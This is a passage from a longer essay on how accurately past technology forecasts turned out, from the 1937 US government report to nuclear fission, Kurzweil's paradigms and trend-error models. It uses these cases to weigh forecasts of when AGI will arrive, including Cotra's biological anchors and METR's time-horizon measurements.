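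Frank Whittle applied for a British patent on a jet engine in 1930, and Hans von Ohain designed one independently in Germany. An aircraft with von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939. Most experts still missed these early signs. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences thought a jet engine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with little more than one pound for a piston engine. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

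A presumptive anomaly in AI would be a theoretical reason to expect current methods to fail beyond a certain point. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors was one such reason, but models that correct their own mistakes have since undermined it.

Nathan Rosenberg, another economic historian, collected cases in which the people closest to an invention misjudged its uses. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be useful mainly where nobody could lay a wire, such as between ships, and did not foresee public broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Labs were at first reluctant to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in the telephone business. Lasers now carry most long-distance telephone and internet traffic, but this required glass fibres clear enough to carry the light, which engineers could not yet make when the first laser worked in 1960.

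In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton complains that histories of technology concentrate on novelties and neglect what people actually use. For example, accounts of the Second World War usually emphasise Germany's tanks, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 horses. Edgerton also argues that an invention matters only as much as it improves on the alternatives. A completely new kind of computing could therefore make little difference to AI if digital chips did the job nearly as well. AI could also change greatly without a major new invention.

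### What the US government missed in 1937

In July 1937 the US government published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, an attempt to foresee important inventions and their social effects. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the work. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report was 450,000 words long.

*A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper article, lists thirteen inventions that the report singled out for study: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, fax transmission, car trailers, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays of nutrient solution). Most became important within a few decades, though petrol from coal and tray agriculture never did in the United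 States.

Critics usually remember the report for omitting nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and computers. The omissions are embarrassing because all five changed the world within about ten years. But people were already working on each of them. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, and British engineers had secretly used radio waves to detect an aircraft in 1935. Frank Whittle ran his first jet engine in April 1937. Alan Turing had published his paper on universal machines, and Konrad Zuse was building a mechanical computer in his parents' flat in Berlin. Only nuclear energy still needed a fundamental discovery, and a physicist had already patented the principle.

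Most of these inventions had already been conceived but were obscure, and some were secret. Ogburn's experts could not have described all of them, but a better-informed group could have described several. An expert panel's list of promising AI methods is probably incomplete for the same reason, though the best method it omits may already be published or in use in a lab.

In one chapter of the report, S. Colum Gilfillan suggested a way to make forecasts without knowing which invention would succeed. He observed that engineers had proposed many different ways to fly safely in fog, so he thought it safe to predict that someone would solve the problem. Arithmetic supports his prediction if the attempts are independent. If ten independent attempts each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The chance is much lower if they all depend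 on the same doubtful assumption.

### Clarke's two lists

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published two lists of inventions and discoveries, one unexpected and the other expected. The unexpected list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording, the transistor, and ways of finding out what stars are made of. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of them much in advance. The expected list includes cars, flying machines, submarines, telephones, robots and artificial life, but also immortality, invisibility and teleportation.

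Most of the things on Clarke's expected list are old wishes, such as flying, that people could describe by saying what the invention would do. Many of the unexpected ones depended on physics that nobody knew, or did something that few people had thought to wish for. The lists can't show what proportion of inventions come as a surprise, because Clarke gave no rule for deciding what counted as expected and put only real achievements on the unexpected list.

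A machine more intelligent than people belongs with robots on Clarke's list of expected inventions, even if the computing it needs belongs on his unexpected list. But the expected list also includes teleportation, so expecting an invention for a long time is poor evidence that it will come.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

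Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that eight experts independently marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that came true, to 5, which meant roughly "what were they thinking?" A mark of 3 meant that the prediction had not come true yet but still might. Albright averaged the marks and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

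Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, says that someone who projected the pace of change from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, medicines and new materials, and underestimated it only in electronics. Both findings can be true, because a forecast that businesses will use computers everywhere by 2000 is correct even if computers improve much faster than the forecaster imagined. The surprise in electronics was how far the change went.

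Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a bigger problem than their accuracy. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considers the charitable reading that they meant something weaker, but rejects it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so the hundred forecasts on the main list should each have been more than 83 per cent likely. If each forecast had an independent 90 per cent chance of coming true, about 90 would have done so, with a standard deviation of 3. A result of 45 would be 15 standard deviations too low. The forecasts were not independent, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

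### Why scorers disagree

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky reports a check on predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame came from their stories rather than their predictions. Researchers searched about a third of their nonfiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous. Clarke's predictions about distant dates split almost evenly between right and wrong. The last two columns show how much the results depend on how the scorer treats ambiguous cases.

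| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks these results are respectable because many of the predictions were not obvious. Of the predictions the scorers rated as difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right, but Heinlein got only 1 out of 17.

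The software engineer Dan Luu is much stricter. He counts near misses as misses and refuses to score a statement that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove it false. A widely repeated article cited a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions as evidence that he was 86 per cent accurate. Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7 per cent. The gap comes mostly from giving or refusing credit for vague wording, late arrivals and things that happened only in part.

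Luu's stricter standard is better for judging forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a forecast has failed if the machine arrives twenty years late. Karnofsky's more generous standard makes sense for judging whether people can foresee what kinds of technology are coming, since a forecaster can score poorly under strict rules and still have a good general picture of the future. However, Luu finds that most of the futurists he checked also got the general picture wrong.

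A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Luu mentions the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old studies rarely compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people from the same year. Few forecasters stated probabilities, and many forecasts were too vague to score. He commissioned a larger check, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-term Forecasts*, which collected 769 forecasts from 17 documents and validated 435 of them, but he found the results hard to learn from for many of the same reasons.

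Wise (1976), *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, may be the most relevant study for step 4. Wise compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same, which people often treat as the safe assumption, were neither significantly more nor significantly less accurate than predictions of change. Technical experts were only slightly more accurate than other people.

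### Famous misses and forgotten hits

Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Believers list predictions that came true, and skeptics list embarrassing failures. The failures are more entertaining, so people probably remember them better. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 forecasts are right, and that people remember half of the wrong ones but only one in fifty of the right ones. They will remember 50 failures and 18 successes, and conclude that forecasters are usually wrong.

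Some famous wrong predictions were never made. Many books report that Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. Nobody has found any evidence that he said it.

Hudson Maxim, an explosives inventor now largely forgotten, made predictions around 1900 that mostly turned out to be close to the truth, according to Invention & Technology. H. G. Wells also did well. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an estimate that about 80 per cent of the dozens of predictions in his 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. However, "at least partly" is a generous standard, and the estimate appeared in a magazine for futurists.

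Futurists have the opposite bias when they describe their own records. Andy Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored about 67 per cent on their own forecasts, and says that Albright's lower figures were sobering. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. Complete lists of predictions, such as Kahn and Wiener's, are therefore a better guide to how forecasts usually turn out than single cases, which illustrate how a surprise can happen.

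### Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1942

The most famous case is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago.

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the roughly half a million that each proton carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. The experimenters therefore used about three million times as much energy as the splits released, and better equipment could not have made up that difference.

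Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper, and it annoyed him. Soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of a way around the problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more, and the number would double at every step. After about 80 doublings, the chain started by a single neutron would have split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

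Szilard didn't know which element would do this, or whether any would. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He tried several elements without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it might as well withdraw the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting in two.

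Physicists could have known this four years earlier. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and must have split some of it, but he thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but almost nobody took her seriously.

What people could foresee therefore depended on who they were and when they asked. Anyone who followed physics before the First World War could know that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, and Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. From September 1933 Szilard could say what kind of reaction would release the energy, but not when it would be achieved. Within weeks of the news of fission spreading in January 1939, many physicists saw that a chain reaction might be possible, but they disagreed about the odds. Szilard recalled that Fermi called it a remote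 possibility and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, said ten per cent.

By the spring of 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron on average. After that, progress depended more on money and organisation. Mills and Mills (2020) call the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, one of the clearest examples of a government directing large-scale organised research towards a practical goal. Fermi's reactor started up on 2 December 1942.

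This history supports step 4. A forecaster in 1937 had no good way to predict the discovery of fission the following year, and even the man who had patented the chain reaction was losing hope. But the history counts against the conclusion that an unforeseeable discovery must be far away. It also suggests that a surprise can arrive quickly when the resources it needs are already in place. By 1939 there were already trained physicists, known uranium deposits and governments able to pay. If someone discovered a missing AI method today and it ran on existing chips, the data centres to run it would already exist.

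One case isn't enough to tell how long such waits usually last, and the wait for fusion power has been long. By 1939 physicists understood how stars release energy by joining nuclei, but more than eighty years later companies are still trying to build a commercial fusion power station.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps more systematically. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, according to the *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and eventually measured 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the fastest journey across the Atlantic.

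The researchers measured each jump in years of normal progress. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later a new machine reaches 800, a gain of 200 units that would normally have taken 100 years. It took only five, so the size of the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it also lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

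The researchers found 88 jumps worth ten years or more, 39 of them large. Fourteen were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of these 14. Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat that percentage as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) discusses what may have caused each of the ten discontinuities. Two depended on surprising basic science. For about a thousand years, explosives had been between half and twice as powerful as TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The other case was a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance above 90 kelvin. Physicists had thought a 1957 theory ruled this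 out above about 30 kelvin.

Two more jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes could not cross the Atlantic, so their speed did not count towards the record for crossing it. When one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles were similar, because an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far. Grace thinks that someone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this jump.

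Several others owed more to ambition or unusual demand than to new ideas. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about five times as heavy as any before it and lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War sent shells about 25 miles up and was meant mainly to frighten Parisians. The list also includes two transatlantic telegraph cables, for which the businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money after repeated failures. The others were an Egyptian pyramid and the George Washington Bridge in New York.

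So most of the ten didn't need an idea that nobody had thought of. Someone tracking the right measurements could have anticipated at least one of them, though not the nuclear weapon or the superconductor. The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve the researcher expects. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed the steeper hyperbolic curve that seems to fit the earlier data.

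Measures of a single feature, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures of how well a product did its main job averaged 0.3. Some celebrated inventions caused no jump in the measures the researchers checked. Penicillin did not move American syphilis deaths as much as ten years ahead of their trend, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective drug. Neither of the two AI trends jumped. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that trend covered only two years, so it is weak evidence.

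### Unforeseen devices, uses and dates

An unforeseen device, an unforeseen use and an unforeseen date are different kinds of surprise, but people who argue about surprise often treat them as the same. In 1894 nobody had foreseen X-rays. The laser's inventors had built the device but could not foresee most of its uses. People knew they wanted powered flight and what they would use it for, but not when they would get it.

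Forecasters seem best at judging what will be possible. Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that educated opinion has nearly always underestimated future technology, while futurists judged feasibility fairly well but were often too optimistic about dates. He thinks nobody has been good at predicting long-term social effects. Wise's figures support this, since predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is one reason to put more trust in a forecast that superintelligence will come than in a description of life after it.

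Step 4 is about dates, which forecasts can put too early or too late. Edward Tenner, a technology writer interviewed by the Taipei Times (2023), blames many delays on "reverse salients", stubborn bottlenecks that hold back a whole field. His examples include clean energy and a universal cure for cancer. But F. H. Clauser, an engineer quoted in *Conservatives*, said in 1967 that checks on old forecasts of aircraft, engines and radar always found that engineers had been too cautious, because the problems in front of them looked so hard that they expected progress to level off.

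Being close to an invention doesn't prevent this mistake. In *Anticipations* (1901), Wells thought a successful aeroplane would probably fly before 1950. The same year, after a disappointing season of glider tests, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur later said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

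## Extending a trend across a change of technology

Wilbur Wright's fifty years was a guess he made after one bad season, whereas people who forecast the singularity usually measure how fast a technology has been improving and assume it will keep improving at about the same rate. The second ending of step 5 is an objection to this method, because if the singularity needs a new kind of computing, measurements of the present kind are no evidence of when it would happen. Earlier changes of technology provide a partial test, because some of them have records from before and after the change.

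### S-curves

Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. On a graph, their performance makes a stretched letter S. The usual formula for such a curve is

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the limit, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the technology is halfway to its limit.

Early on, this curve is very hard to tell from an exponential one. A technology at 1 per cent of its limit is 1 per cent below the exponential it started on, and at 10 per cent of its limit it is 10 per cent below. Ordinary variation from year to year can easily hide a 10 per cent shortfall, yet by then the technology has at most 3.3 doublings left. Forecasters therefore have to learn about the limit from something other than the curve, as engineers in the 1920s learned from aerodynamics that propellers would work badly near the speed of sound.

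A series of S-curves can still form a steady exponential trend. Suppose a new technology appears every ten years, and each follows the same S-curve as the one before but levels off 100 times higher. Each decade's graph is then the same as the previous decade's, with every number multiplied by 100. Performance rises by an average of 58 per cent a year for as long as the series lasts, although each technology eventually stops improving.

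The trend continues only if each successor technology arrives on time. If one is ten years late, performance hardly changes for a decade, and afterwards it stays 100 times below the old trend unless the new technology improves unusually fast. The mathematics does not guarantee that successors will arrive on time, so anyone who extends a trend across a change of technology needs another reason to expect it.

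### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil thinks he has found a trend that continues across changes of technology. The chart in his 2001 essay on accelerating returns plots 49 calculators and computers by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. He sorts them into five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to the fifth. Kurzweil estimates that the speed a given sum buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

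He explained the cause to Edge. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were already working in radios and other small markets. When people can see that one paradigm is ending, he argues, more of them start working on the next. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that at least twenty technologies were candidates to take over from Moore's law, and that it was hard to predict which would prevail. He therefore accepts half of step 4. He claims only that plenty of people will be looking for the next technology by the time they need it, not that he knows what it will be.

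The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kurzweil picked the machines knowing how computing had developed, and he decided where one paradigm ended and the next began. The economist William Nordhaus later collected his own figures on computing since the nineteenth century. He also found an enormous rise, but the trend became much steeper around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace moving parts. Someone who extended the trend of mechanical calculators in 1935 would have badly underestimated the computers of 1965.

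Growth since then has been steadier than Kurzweil expected, because the doubling time has not kept shrinking. According to Genewein and colleagues, better hardware has multiplied computing power per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades. That is one doubling every 1.7 years and a total increase of about 37 billion times.

### Two trends that stopped

Kurzweil's case is weaker because some other technologies have not followed the same pattern. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 cruised at about 570. Airliners in 2026 are no faster than the 707, but they would fly at more than 14,000 miles an hour if speeds had kept growing at the same percentage rate.

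This trend had already continued through one change of technology, from propellers to jets, and the next technology was also ready. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles an hour from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, its sonic boom kept it from flying fast over land, and only two airlines bought it. So a trend can end even after people have built its next paradigm and put it into service, if too few customers want to pay for it.

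Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, is a more awkward example for Kurzweil because it comes from computing itself. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 steps a second in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. Another 22 years at the same rate would have brought chips to more than a trillion steps a second, but the fastest ordinary processors now run at about six billion because faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply.

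Chip designers responded by putting several processors on each chip to work at the same time. Graphics chips, which took this furthest with thousands of simple processors, turned out to suit neural networks very well. Clock speed stalled, so anyone forecasting AI from it would have gone wrong after 2004, but computing power per dollar kept rising with no noticeable break. Broad measures seem to survive changes of technology better than narrow ones, because engineers have more ways to improve them.

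Even so, research doesn't always deliver what people need. Drug companies would pay a great deal for more productive research, but by Thorstad's figures, a billion dollars of research now produces far fewer approved drugs than in the 1950s.

### What became of the sixth paradigm

In the early 2000s Kurzweil told Edge that computing would move into the third dimension within ten or fifteen years. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional molecular computing, and he favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, as the technology for it. He said experts now universally believed that molecular computing would arrive well before Moore's law ran out.

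Manufacturers did start building chips in three dimensions, though mostly for memory. Since 2013 they have made flash memory in stacked layers, now often more than 200 of them, and AI chips sit beside stacks of memory. Molecular computing has not arrived. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors, but Nvidia's H100, which went on sale three years later, has 80 billion silicon transistors.

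Kurzweil was therefore wrong about the replacement but roughly right about the trend, which continued because engineers found more improvements to silicon than he expected. This supports extrapolation, since the forecast held even though he was wrong about how it would come true. But it gives little support to his theory that paradigm shifts keep the curve going, because the shift he predicted hasn't happened yet.

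### A new method that starts where the old one stalls

In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument about AI methods in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks that even a new paradigm for AGI would almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Most critics want to replace only the more recent methods, such as the transformer or the language model.

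Labs have little reason to bet on a replacement for language models while larger ones keep getting better. If they stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion in which the labs try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume from where it had stalled, at the same rate as before. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building bigger systems, which now exist. He also thinks the wait for a new method could be short, based on the spacing of past advances. He concludes that extending the progress of language models may give about the right date for AGI even if language models never become AGI.

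The point about existing computers is a good one. Suppose language models stalled and the labs needed two years to find a replacement. If companies kept improving chips and buying more of them at the pace Genewein and colleagues report, computing power would grow 3.75-fold a year, and the new method would start with about 14 times as much as the old one had when it stalled. The labs might recover much of the lost time at once. But a long stall could frighten investors, and rising investment accounts for most of the growth in computing power.

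Alexander's argument is weaker on the proposals themselves. Transistors were already on sale when vacuum tubes reached their limit, but LeCun's and Sutton's methods have yet to match language models, and we can't tell how much of this is due to lack of money. The method that works may also be one that no lab has yet. "A few months" is therefore a guess about the most favourable case.

The assumption that progress would resume "at the same rate" has mixed support. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander finds only two times in the history of AI so far when a trend changed pace. Around 2010, the computing power used in the largest training runs began to grow faster. Around 2024, when models learned to reason at length before answering, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also began to grow faster. Both changes may have been accelerations partly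 because companies adopt a new method only once it beats the old one, so the record includes successful changes and leaves out long waits that haven't ended.

### How forecast errors grow

To learn how often trends continue, we need to test the same forecasting rule on many technologies rather than rely on single cases such as Concorde. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and beer. For each one, they fitted a rule to the costs up to a past date and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

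They tested six rules, two of which matter most here. The first is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however many units are made. The second is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. Nagy and colleagues confirmed the economist Devendra Sahal's explanation, which is that the two laws are the same if production grows exponentially. For example, if total production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by 20 per cent every two years, as a version of Moore's law would predict. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological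 progress?* (2017) adds that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. The two laws are therefore not independent evidence, and citing both adds little support.

If investment in AI collapsed, progress would slow under Wright's law but not under Moore's. These data can't show which law is right, because production of the technologies they cover rarely fell by much. Wright's law seems more plausible for AI, since better systems don't appear unless someone pays for them.

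Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. A shock is never undone, so a bad year moves the whole future path. K is the standard deviation of the shocks, and the forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes. A forecast τ years ahead then has two sources of error:

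- The future shocks add up. Each has a variance of K², so τ of them have a variance of K²τ.
- The estimate of the trend is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². This adds K²τ²/m.

The total variance is therefore K²(τ + τ²/m). With ten years of data, this is 1.1K² for a forecast one year ahead and 20K² for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, rises from 1.05K to 4.47K. On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year forecast is only about 4.3 times as uncertain as a one-year forecast.

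In Farmer and Lafond's figures, for example, the cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, or about 39 per cent, and K was 0.24.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times cheaper | a factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | 150 times cheaper | a factor of 2.9 |
| 20 | 22,000 times cheaper | a factor of 6.4 |

Ten years ahead, the forecaster would expect transistors to be between about 50 and 430 times cheaper. That range is wide but still informative. The true range is a little wider because ten observations don't measure K precisely, which raises the average squared error by a factor of 9/7. Unusually good or bad years also tend to come in runs, and allowing for this can roughly double the variance.

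Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making thousands of forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The spread of the errors roughly matched the adjusted formula. They found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable. Milk got cheaper by 2 per cent a year and had a K of 0.02, while for DNA sequencing both figures were above 0.8. AI is improving faster than anything in their data, so forecasts of its progress will probably have unusually large errors.

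### The breaks that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement never changes and that every shock comes from the same bell curve. Some of the 53 technologies did change trend suddenly, and the tests include the errors this caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But a forecaster who had applied the formula to airliner speed in 1958 would have had no warning that speeds were about to stop rising.

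The choice of technologies also makes the method look better. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will keep improving. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Nuclear power became two or three times more expensive over a period in which solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper. Technologies that never reached the market have no prices, so they can't appear in the data.

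Most of these series follow a single product, such as polystyrene or the hard disk, rather than a need met by a succession of products. They are good evidence that trends carry some information, but only modest evidence about what happens when one technology replaces another. They also measure cost, which is easier to forecast than when someone will build a machine that does not yet exist.

### Biological anchors

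The best-known attempt to turn a computing trend into a date for advanced AI is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the world. Nobody knew the amount, so she used comparisons with biology, called anchors. One started from the computing power of the human brain, and another used all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90 per cent of the weight among the anchors and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that they were all far too low. She then estimated when a lab would be able to afford that much computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

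In a later essay, Alexander checks Cotra's assumptions against what happened. She predicted the huge rise in spending on data centres quite well. Her large error was about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, but it tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of how little computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet's 2012 results. That was by then an easy task with less room for improvement, and she had then lowered the estimate further. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

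With her other, smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Alexander estimates that it had to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7. In 2025, John Crox did a more careful recalculation using a newer version of the model that had given 2043, and got 2030. AGI has not arrived, so we don't yet know which date is closer. But one wrong rate, in a model that got most other things right, moved the forecast by more than a decade.

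### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast people's knowledge of algorithms improves, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. A forecast is unreliable if any of the three is unknown, and only the first follows a steady trend. The second is much harder to measure, and he thinks we know almost nothing about the third.

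Yudkowsky's example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. Yudkowsky notes that they reached it in 2008, only two years earlier than Moravec expected. Human-level AI didn't follow, because nobody knew what program to run on them.

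Moravec's forecast is the best example of the second ending of step 5, since the trend continued on schedule and the date was still wrong. It also shows that accurately forecasting one ingredient can make people too confident about the whole. However, Moravec made a single estimate from hardware alone, whereas Cotra included algorithms and spread her probability over most of a century.

Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with AGI arriving soon, and he expected it sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if present methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. On this view an unknown method can only shorten the wait, much as Deutsch argued about unknown solutions. Cotra's estimate would then work best as a rough latest date, but only if present methods would eventually produce AGI, which contradicts step 1.

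Alexander concluded in 2026 that AI progress had stayed measurable and fairly smooth, without the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Cotra's faith in steady trends had therefore held up, but so had Yudkowsky's complaint about unmeasured factors, because the trend in algorithms was where her model failed.

### Effective compute

People have since measured Yudkowsky's second factor. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms provide a threefold gain each year. This gain has continued for about a decade and comes largely from many small improvements, with only a minor share from breakthroughs such as the transformer. The finding is an important reply to step 4, because the combined effect of these improvements was steady enough to extrapolate even though nobody could have described most of them in advance. An insurer can similarly predict the number of car accidents next year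 without knowing who will have one.

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will be 10 billion times greater in a decade. Genewein and colleagues call their estimate conservative and cite a more recent study in which algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about a thousand. They also expect the growth to follow an S-curve eventually, but say nobody knows where it will flatten.

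A bigger uncertainty is Yudkowsky's third factor, what this computing power will achieve. Genewein and colleagues leave the answer open. If each new ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, abilities will increase by equal steps each year. If they grow in proportion to effective compute, they will increase exponentially. Choosing between these possibilities requires measuring the abilities themselves.

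### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited attempt to extend a trend across a change of technology. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models usually succeed on tasks that take people a short time and fail on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

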